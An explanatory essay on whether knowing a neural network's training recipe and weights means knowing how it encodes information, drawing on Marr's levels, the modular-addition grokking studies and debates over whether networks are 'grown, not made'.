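# Knowing how a neural network is trained and run, and knowing how it encodes information

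## What is known about a neural network and what is in question

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts out other numbers, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that take in text in numerical form and put out a probability for each word that might come next. Engineers write down the network's arithmetic, gather examples and run a procedure that sets the constants automatically. They can then look up any constant, yet many of them say they do not understand how their networks work. Other people find this claim puzzling or plainly false.

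Much of that disagreement concerns information. A trained language model can finish the sentence "The capital of France is", so it must hold the answer in some form. What is that form, and does someone who knows the training procedure and the arithmetic already know it?

### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable constants are called weights, or parameters. In the simplest networks, units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. With this rule, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 4 and 1 computes 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 1 and passes on 1. If it receives 2 and 3, the sum is −2 and it passes on 0. These intermediate results are called activations, and the whole layer-by-layer run from input to output is called the forward pass. When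 people use a trained network, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. A large language model can have billions or even trillions of them, and researchers, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, have no idea how to choose good values in advance. They start with random values, have the model guess the next word in a snippet of text, and let a separate algorithm nudge the weights so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. Then they repeat this trillions of times. The usual nudging algorithm is gradient descent, which fits on one line:

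θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is the full list of weights and t counts the steps. L is the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps the steps short. If a weight is 0.40, its gradient entry is 2, and η is 0.01, then the new weight is 0.40 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.38. Each step updates every weight in this way.

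So what exactly does a developer know? Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, name four components that characterise any such system:

- the architecture, meaning which operations the network performs and in what order;
- the data, meaning the examples themselves;
- the objective, meaning the formula for the loss;
- the learning rule, meaning the update equation above, the way of drawing the random starting values, and settings such as η.

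Together these make up the training recipe. Somebody had to write each part down as code or mathematics, which is why Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, counts the recipe among the things people are guaranteed to understand. Simon and colleagues stress that a researcher can also record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and that few fast-moving sciences have such visible governing equations. They see "complexity", not "opacity", as the obstacle to a theory. The four components interact nonlinearly, with enormous numbers of variables involved at once, and although anyone with the data can read each example, nobody has found a simple description of the data as a whole.

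Commercial secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing ChatGPT's weights and the details of its training. Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that OpenAI's employees presumably have this information, even if no single employee has all of it. How the network encodes information is a puzzle for them too. Quanta Magazine compares their position to that of a neuroscientist with a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and adds that all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

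### What an encoding is

The readings are numbers, and a number can stand for anything. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, David Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit, plus the rules by which it does so. His example is the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

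An encoding in a neural network is the scheme by which its weights or activations hold information. The scheme specifies which patterns of numbers represent what, and how later steps use them. People agreed on the rules for numerals and can state them, but nobody set such rules for a trained network. Gradient descent produced whatever scheme the network has, and a proposed scheme describes the network only if the network's computation uses it.

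A made-up case is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a network reads a time, such as "two o'clock", and has to give the hour three hours later. Somewhere in the middle, two activations hold the hour h as

(cos 30h°, sin 30h°)

The hour has become an angle, at 30° per hour because twelve hours make a full circle. Two o'clock is 60°, and its pair of numbers is (0.50, 0.87). The next layer swaps the two numbers and then negates the first, which gives (−0.87, 0.50), the pair for 150°, or five o'clock.

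Anyone who has the weights can carry out these steps exactly, for every input, without knowing that (0.50, 0.87) means "2" or that the numbers represent times. They see only that two numbers swap places and one changes sign. Someone who knows the encoding sees a quarter turn of a circle. The same layer turns eleven o'clock, (0.87, −0.50), into (0.50, 0.87), so the answer is 2 and not 14. Without the encoding, this looks like a coincidence. With it, one can explain that the network needs no special rule for going past twelve because the hours lie on a circle.

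An investigator who looked at one activation at a time would not work out how the network encodes the hour. The first activation peaks at twelve o'clock and is lowest at six, so an investigator who watched it alone might well call it a detector for hours near twelve. That label is half right, and it makes the next layer impossible to understand. The first activation is 0.50 at both two and ten o'clock, and only the second distinguishes them, with a value of 0.87 at two and −0.87 at ten.

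The task does not determine the encoding either. Twelve activations could each stand for one hour, with a 1 for the current hour and 0 everywhere else, and adding three hours would then mean moving the 1 three places along. Or a single activation could hold the hour divided by twelve, which would require an extra step when the sum goes past twelve. Networks using these different encodings would give identical answers. Marr writes more generally that there is usually a wide choice of representation for a given process, and that the choice of algorithm often depends on the representation.

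He also gives a real example of such a question, from human vision. People who judged the orientation of surfaces made errors of about the same size over a wide range of orientations. Stevens concluded from this in 1979 that the visual system holds the relevant quantities as angles, not as their cosines or sines. An error of 0.05 in a cosine shifts the angle by about 18° near 0° but by only about 3° near 90°, so a system that held cosines with equal noise throughout should judge some orientations much less accurately than others. Whether the system holds angles or cosines is a question with an answer, and behaviour can provide evidence about it even when nobody can inspect the system directly.

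The meaning of the pair also depends on how earlier layers set it and how later steps use it. If the earlier layers set the same two activations from the names of months, the same arithmetic takes February to May. A description of the encoding therefore has to cover how the activations connect to the input and to the later steps, as well as their values.

### Form and contents

People arguing about neural networks often confuse the form of an encoding with its contents, and either can be unknown. The form is the general scheme, and the contents are the particular facts and skills that a network stores with it. In the clock network, the form is that an angle, given by its cosine and sine, represents the hour. The content on a particular occasion is that the hour is two.

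The same division applies to the weights. If the network has also learned from its examples that a certain bakery opens at seven, that fact is content, and the way the weights store opening hours is form. A customer who asks the network when the bakery opens learns the content but not the form. A researcher could work out how the weights store opening hours in general without ever looking up this bakery.

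The disagreement that matters here is about the form in which a network encodes information, and some bad arguments on both sides fail to address it. "We know what is in the model, because we know what was in its training data" is at most a claim about contents. So is the complaint that no human being could list everything in a trillion weights. No one could list everything in a national library either, even if every librarian understood its catalogue system. The distinction between form and contents may not be perfectly clean, however. If a network stored each fact in its own way, a description of the form would be about as long as a list of the contents, and there would be little general scheme to describe.

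### Marr's three levels

Marr's chapter also offers a way to classify the disputed knowledge. He held that completely understanding a device that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. At the level of the task, the cash register adds rather than multiplies because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the bill. At the level of algorithm and representation, it typically uses decimal digits and adds them from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds nine. At the level of physical implementation, it is made of cogs or transistors, though a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a person can know the task and the hardware thoroughly and still be wrong about the algorithm.

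Researchers have applied this scheme to neural networks in two quite different ways. Hamrick and Mohamed, in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), brought Marr's levels to machine learning systems, and one of their cases was a network that learns to choose actions for a reward. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that in this case the middle level went to the learning algorithm and the bottom level to choices such as the architecture and its settings. All of that describes how the network came to be. It leaves out what the finished network represents. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the levels together with Marr, later proposed learning as a level of its own. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, noted that engineers who know how to make a machine learn a task can reproduce the ability without understanding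 which algorithms the machine ends up using. A colleague of his, Keith Nishihara, replied that learning might better have three levels to itself. His suggestion gives two columns, here with the clock network as the example:

| Level | The process of training | The trained clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Task | lower the loss on the examples | give the hour three hours later |
| Algorithm and representation | gradient descent on the weights | hold the hour as an angle and turn it by 90° |
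| Physical implementation | software and chips that run the updates | software and chips that run the forward pass |

A developer can fill in the whole column for training. In the column for the trained network, the developer can fill in the bottom cell and at least part of the top one, but the middle cell is in dispute. The developer may not be able to complete the top cell because a language model trained on next-word prediction also acquires abilities that nobody set as a task. Trott's examples include sensitivity to whether a sentence is grammatical and to what a character in a story knows.

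The middle cell could be filled by naming the activations as the representation and the forward pass as the algorithm. Davies and Khakzar call this answer trivial, and write that without some interpretation it is the only one available. For the clock network, the trivial answer would be "two numbers, which change places while one changes sign", which is correct but leaves out the hours. Trott makes the same distinction when he describes the gap in understanding as one between levels of analysis. Researchers know the exact operations inside each component of a language model, but without further investigation they do not know which behaviours the component serves.

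Marr's levels do not fit neural networks perfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation may cut across the two. In the clock network, the changing of places and sign and the quarter turn are the same operation under two descriptions. This overlap is a large part of why reasonable people can disagree about whether the second description adds knowledge. It calls for care with the labels, but it does not show that the two descriptions are equally informative. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) keeps Marr's levels for both brains and language models and holds that understanding either requires all three, though perhaps not within a single study.

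### "Grown, not made"

Researchers often say that neural networks are grown, not made. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a pioneer of research into the insides of networks, said "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024. He compared the architecture to a scaffold and the objective to the light towards which the network grows. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also compares training a network to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, but these determine only roughly where the plant grows. Similarly, developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the working mechanisms emerge from those choices.

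The phrase is accurate in that engineers set the training conditions but do not design the network's interior, which is how they can create something without understanding it. It usefully corrects the assumption that somebody at the company must have programmed each answer.

The plant metaphor misleads in other respects. A gardener has no equation for the growth of a tomato plant and cannot read the state of every cell, whereas a developer has the equation for a network's training, can read the network's state, and can repeat the experiment with one setting changed. Amodei writes that a plant's exact shape is impossible to predict, and a reader will naturally assume the same of the encoding inside a network, but that claim needs its own evidence. How an object was made also does not determine whether anyone understands it. If gradient descent had produced the clock network, a person with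 some patience and a little trigonometry could still work out the circle. Trott objects that the metaphor does not convey what people fail to understand, or why. He prefers to say plainly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

Amodei's own list of systems that people understand in principle but not in detail includes a better comparison, cellular automata. These are grids of cells that change according to a short, fully known rule and can still surprise the person who wrote it. Later in the same interview, Olah offers another better comparison, likening the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the memory it works on. This is right about readability, since anyone can print out a compiled program but very few people can follow one. However, a compiled program normally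 started as text in which a programmer named the variables, and no such text ever existed for a trained network. Gyges remarks that it is odd for people to reverse-engineer their own product, since they normally do this to things that others made and kept secret.

### The question

The weights and the input together determine every activation, and therefore how the network encodes information. But a person can know the weights and the input without knowing the encoding. Marr's example of a bottle of gas illustrates the difference. The motions of the particles determine the temperature, but physicists do not describe heat with one equation per particle. They describe the gas as a whole, and they had to find that description and then show that it agrees with the motions.

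"Derivable" can also mean either that someone could predict the encoding from the recipe before training starts, or that they could work it out from the finished weights. The clock network's encoding can be worked out fairly easily from its weights, but the recipe alone might have led to the circle, to twelve separate activations or to something else.

Some writers hold that knowing the mechanism is understanding the model. Others hold that people can understand the training recipe but not the encoding that results, and a third group holds that the encoding is a further fact for research to discover. They disagree about whether knowing the recipe and the forward pass amounts to knowing the encoding, makes it possible to derive the encoding, or leaves the encoding an open question.

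## A worked case: a network that adds numbers modulo 113

The clock network is a made-up example, but researchers have trained real networks on almost the same task and then worked out how they perform it. The best-known case comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network adds two whole numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. So 60 + 70 gives 17, just as ten o'clock plus five hours gives three o'clock. The network is a tiny version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and the team published the code that trains it.

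### The recipe and the weights

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, or that either is a quantity.

An embedding matrix, a table of weights, assigns 128 activations to each symbol. An attention layer with four parts, called heads, combines the activations of the two numbers. A layer of 512 neurons then replaces negative results with zero. Two final matrices turn the 512 activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The network has about 227,000 weights. The loss is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. Training uses AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent, for 40,000 steps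 with a learning rate of 0.001, and each step uses the whole training set. AdamW includes weight decay, set here to 1, which shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step.

After about 1,400 steps, the network gave the right answers for its training pairs but still failed on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs climbed to nearly 100% only around step 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

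At this point the team had the entire training recipe, every weight and good evidence that the network could add, but they didn't know how it added. The recipe didn't specify how to represent a number. The network's success on the test pairs showed that it hadn't just memorized the training sums, but not what it did instead. The network doesn't add the numbers in the ordinary way and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, as a person writing the program probably would. Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, found an early clue when he noticed that the network's internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Nanda then worked out the method from the weights, with a good deal of manual effort.

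### The method

The network places each number on a circle, as the clock network did, but it uses several circles at once. On each circle, neighbouring numbers are a fixed angle w apart:

w = k × 360° / 113

Here k is a whole number, the frequency of that circle. For k = 14, the angle is about 44.6°, and counting through all 113 numbers goes round the circle 14 times. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The calculation runs as follows.

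1. For each frequency, the embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).
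4. The output matrices add up the five values of cos(w(a+b−c)), one per frequency, and the total is the score for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If c equals a+b, or differs from it by 113, the cosine is 1 on all five circles, so the right answer gets the highest total.

Step 2 is the awkward step because it requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, whereas an ordinary layer only multiplies activations by fixed weights. An attention head can form such products because it computes from the input what share of its output to take from each position, then multiplies the activations at each position by that share. According to Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads form products in this way, for one frequency each. The other two strengthen all five frequencies, and the neurons do the rest of step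 2.

### One sum by hand

With modulus 7 and a single frequency, k = 1, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let a = 3 and b = 5, so that the sum is 8 and the right answer is 1. The angle w is 360°/7, or 51.4°. The number 3 then sits at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 sits at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

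sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

This is the point at 51.4°, where the number 1 sits, although at no stage did the calculation produce an 8 and take away 7. The scores cos(w(8−c)) are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers, a single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. On the circle with k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer eight places away scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, just short of a full turn of 113. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two circles is 0.008, against 2 for the right answer. A wrong answer sixteen places away scores high on both circles (0.99 and 0.96), but well below zero on the circle with k = 52. Nanda and colleagues explain the network's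 use of several frequencies in this way.

### The evidence for this method

The Fourier transform can rewrite any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, so the weights could be written as waves whatever the network had learned. Surprisingly, they need only a few of those frequencies. The embedding matrix has sizeable components at only six, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, approximate the map from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores with an error below 0.55%.

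The team then compared the formulas with the activations. Along each of the ten directions, a single term of the form cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' output. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, of which there are about 1.44 million, one for every combination of a, b and c.

A formula can fit activations that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network itself. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the test pairs. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency raised the loss by only 3%. When the team deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output and kept the rest,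 the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The last result is the most informative, because if the neurons had also held the answer in some other form, deleting ten directions out of 512 should have preserved some of the performance. The improvements matter less than the percentages suggest, since the intact network already made almost no errors.

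Nanda and colleagues repeated the training four times from different random starting values. All four networks used the same method, but with different frequencies: one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another 40, 44 and 53. Whether anyone could derive the frequencies from the training objective is a separate question. The method also appeared in networks with two layers and with the moduli 53 and 109. The method was less tidy when the team replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. In those networks the embeddings were no longer limited to a few frequencies, and with the mildest dropout setting the cosines accounted for only 71% to 74% of the variation in the scores.

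### What happened before the jump

Once the team knew the network's method, they could re-examine the long period when it seemed to make no progress. They computed two new quantities for copies of the network from different points in training. The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the scores, and it measures how well the circles work on their own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies from the scores, and it measures how well the network does without the circles.

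Until about step 1,400, the excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising answers rather than using the circles. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually switched from memorised answers to the circles. From step 9,400 to about 14,000, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, and the test loss finally dropped. Someone watching only accuracy would have dated the new method to the jump in test accuracy, thousands of steps after it began forming.

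To compute these measures, the team needed the key frequencies, which they had read off the finished network rather than worked out from the recipe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the interior of networks, says that researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism first and then use it to evaluate earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that tries all 56 frequencies in turn, but researchers would still have to know to look for waves. They also say that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

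### A different method from different settings

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined whether other networks trained on modular addition use the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the attention layer. In the standard version, the shares that each head assigns to the two numbers depend on the input. In the altered version, the shares are constant, so the attention layer only adds the two sets of activations. Both versions learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. But the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, requires multiplication in step 2, and the altered network cannot use attention to multiply.

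They concluded that the altered network uses another method, which they named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or nearest to. (The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.) In the example with modulus 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27). It lies on the line through the centre at 25.7°, half of the 51.4° at which the number 1 sits. To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network needs absolute values instead of products, and these are easy to build from units that replace negative results with zero. The score for c comes out approximately as

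|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand factor is the Clock's score. The left-hand factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 3 and 5 it is 0.62, so the answer 1 still has the highest score, but that score is 0.62 instead of 1. If the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, all the scores shrink towards zero and the method becomes unreliable. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

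Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by stripping the altered network down to one circle at a time and comparing its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle left, the altered network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, as expected with the Pizza method, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

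The team then varied the strength of attention from constant to standard. As they increased it, networks switched rather sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Attention strength and width are both part of the recipe, so the recipe does affect which method a network learns. But the team had to train and analyse many networks to find out how, and the rule has exceptions. After several tries, they obtained a very wide network with standard attention that met their criteria for the Pizza. Only 34% of their one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The others included networks that arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these for later.

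### One method or two?

If small networks can solve the same simple task in unrelated ways, there is less hope of finding general schemes in large ones. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that the remainders of a number below 91 on division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify it. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Because 113 is prime, it has no such factors, and on their account the networks do something similar but approximate. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, including the right one. The groups for different frequencies share little except the right answer.

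They predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. The account covers all of these partly because it is abstract. It explains what each frequency contributes but doesn't specify how the network combines a with b, which is where Clock and Pizza networks differ.

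Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks divide into Clocks and Pizzas. They examined the sums that neurons sharing a frequency compute just before negative values become zero. As a and b vary, these sums should trace a circle if the network has already added the angles, as the Clock does, and fill a disc if it has only added the two points, as the Pizza does. They filled a disc in both kinds of network, including a Clock model and a Pizza model published by Zhong and colleagues, with over 99% of their variation in two dimensions. A comparison across 703 trained networks found the two designs almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, does produce a different shape,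 a doughnut-like surface called a torus, but the disc is a flattened projection of it.

If they are right, the account by Nanda and colleagues needs correction at step 2. The neurons would receive the sum of two points on a circle and would themselves have to turn it into the angle of a+b. The circles, the handful of frequencies and the final sum of cosines would all stand. This is an inference about the network with modulus 113, since the new experiments used modulus 59, although with the same type of attention. It also remains true that the published Clock and Pizza models differ in how strongly their scores depend on a−b. So part of the disagreement is over how large a difference has to be before it counts as a second method. (There are also rival accounts of networks that multiply the elements of other mathematical groups.)

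Work from 2026 has mostly supported the wave explanation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used modulus 97 and found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's embeddings, compared with about 75% in two simpler networks. The study calls such sparse embeddings universal, but it used only one training run of each type, and Zhong and colleagues found many non-circular networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a very different system, an image generator that does the sums with pictures of numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) works out how neurons with one frequency each combine into the complete method. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover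 waves just because they can represent modular addition.

### Before and after the analysis

Before anyone analysed the network with modulus 113, its makers could have answered many questions about it without knowing that it uses circles to add. They could look up any weight, run any of the 12,769 sums, and learn more by retraining with different settings. Nanda and colleagues did retrain it, and found that the delay disappears when the network trains on 60% or more of the pairs, that with 10% or 20% it never succeeds on the test pairs within 40,000 steps, and that there is no jump without weight decay or some substitute.

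The team had to analyse the network's weights and activations, during and at the end of training, to learn that the network places numbers on circles, which five frequencies matter, that deleting the other frequencies does no harm, and that the method was forming long before test accuracy improved. But researchers can disagree about how to describe the same weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had analysed and came to a different conclusion about how one of them adds.

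## The view that knowing the mechanism is understanding the model

Some scientists reject the claim that nobody understands neural networks. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) compare this claim to mysterianism, the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend that idea to systems that engineers built.

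Guest and colleagues start from what engineers already know about a network. Engineers know its structure, because they designed and built it, and they know its purpose and the mathematical function they want it to approximate. Each unit does roughly what a familiar statistical formula does, and Guest and colleagues see no reason why thousands of units together should be mysterious. They argue that experts can understand a network even if it behaves in ways nobody predicted, as they do with pendulums and databases. They admit one gap, which is the data that a network stores in compressed form, but they regard this as a gap in our knowledge of the world, because the data came from the world.

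In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) similarly writes that language models are "designed and built" and that their operating principles are known, although their complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output. In an Italian blog post, Vannacci adds that our ignorance about human thought is no reason to conclude that we are ignorant about systems we made. The philosopher Chirimuuta accepts part of this. She discusses how opaque neural networks are, but says it would be wrong to call them literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their architecture and workings.

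These arguments are a good answer to anyone who talks as if the inside of a network were hidden. But the people who built the network that adds modulo 113 knew everything on Guest and colleagues' list before they found out that it adds using circles. Do any of the arguments show that they understood the network before then?

### "We designed and built them"

Engineers designed the architecture and the training procedure, but they did not choose the weights. Gyges describes gradient descent as a search in which people know the problem but not the solution. Similarly, an engineer who writes a program to find the shortest route through fifty cities has designed the search but not the route.

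The claim to know the target function also means different things for different networks. The addition network's target function is (a + b) mod 113, which anyone can write down and check on all 12,769 pairs. A language model is trained to approximate the probability of each possible next word after any stretch of text. Nobody can write that function down, but developers have a huge number of examples of it and a formula that scores the model's guesses.

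Vannacci draws a stronger conclusion from the same premise. He holds that the known mechanism, which he describes as "statistical optimization of token prediction", is enough to explain what language models do. (A token is a word or part of a word.) But this explanation fits good and bad models equally well. The addition network had the same architecture, objective and training data at step 1,400, when it failed on new sums, as at step 14,000, when it got almost all of them right. Only something that changed between those steps can explain the difference.

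The weights did change, and the developers had recorded them. A defender can therefore say, correctly, that the weights and the arithmetic together explain every answer, but the same is true of any network. Vannacci would accept that a system has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. If the mechanism includes the weights, no computer program could pass this test, however intelligent it was.

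### One unit and many

Guest and colleagues compare a single unit to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With one input x, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Suppose x is the number of hours a student has studied, p is the probability of passing an exam, μ is 10 and s is 2. A student who studies for 10 hours has a 0.5 probability of passing, and one who studies for 14 hours has a probability of 0.88. Each extra hour multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.65. Many units in neural networks follow the same formula, and units that instead replace negative sums with zero are even simpler. Guest and colleagues ask why, if we understand one such unit, we should stop understanding when there are hundreds or thousands.

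One reason is that part of what we understand about the regression comes from outside the formula. We know what 14 means because somebody counted hours. Deep inside a network, a unit receives the outputs of other units, and nobody has labelled them. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, says the calculations are sometimes very simple, but it is still impossible to know what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. The addition network shows that "impossible" is too strong, though finding the meaning took work.

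Many units can also do things that one unit cannot. Suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two switches, x₁ and x₂, is on, with 1 for on and 0 for off. A single unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 if the total is positive. The total must be positive when only one switch is on, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The total must not be positive when both switches are off, so b is zero or negative. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both switches are on. No choice of weights avoids this, and logistic regression has the same limitation. Minsky and Papert studied limits of this kind in 1969, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats their work as an early attempt to classify what networks can and cannot compute.

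Two units feeding into a third can solve the problem, and in more than one way. Write r(z) for the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Here are two solutions:

- Network A computes r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1). It counts the switches that are on, and cancels the count if it reaches two.
- Network B computes r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁). It measures how different the switches are.

| Switches | Network A | Network B |
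|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

These networks have the same architecture and purpose, and the same target on the four cases that define the task. Every unit in them is easy to understand. Yet they use different methods, and if someone replaces the switches with dimmers and sets both to half, the networks give opposite answers. So a person could know everything on Guest and colleagues' list and not know which method a network uses. One can read the method off a handful of weights almost at a glance, but Nanda and colleagues had to do a good deal of analysis to find the method in a network with 227,000 weights.

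The argument from single units would also apply to the brain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that scientists understand the biological neuron well too, and that neither kind of neuron does anything mysterious by itself. If understanding the unit were enough, we would be well on the way to understanding the brain, yet Vannacci's argument depends on our not understanding the mind. He could reply that we built the networks and know all their connections, which is a real difference. But then his argument rests on our knowledge of the connections, and the comparison with a single logistic regression adds little.

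### Pendulums and gases

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists understand it and know its equations, but they cannot predict its movement for long, because a tiny error in measuring the starting position soon grows into a large one. Guest and colleagues are right that a system can surprise experts who understand it, so surprise does not by itself show a lack of understanding.

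Researchers who study the inside of networks face a different problem from the pendulum's, where the obstacle is measurement. They have the network's weights and input, and anyone with enough computing power can run the forward pass and see the output. They lack an account of how all those operations produce the result. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a 2023 statement by Anthropic that its researchers understand the mathematics of each neuron, but not why the operations lead to the behaviour they see.

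A gas is a better comparison. A gas released into the left half of an empty box spreads through the whole box and does not go back. The laws of motion for a single particle do not explain this, because every collision could equally well run in reverse. Counting the possible arrangements does. With only 100 particles, each equally likely to be in either half, the probability of finding all of them on the left is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A real box contains vastly more particles, so the probability is far smaller. This is a simple example of statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large collections from the behaviour of their parts. Physicists learned a great deal from statistical mechanics, although they had long known the laws for single particles.

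The gas example shows only that there can be more to know about a collection than about its members. The gas was a favourable case because its particles are alike and their differences average out. Training adjusts every unit in a neural network separately, so large networks may have no comparably simple description. But the addition network does have one, which consists of a handful of circles.

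### The stored data

Guest and colleagues say that the data inside the model is what we fail to understand. They compare a library of paper documents with a digital version that people can search using a query language, a formal language for requesting records from a database. A researcher who visits either library is interested in the documents, not in the paper or the query language, however sophisticated that language is.

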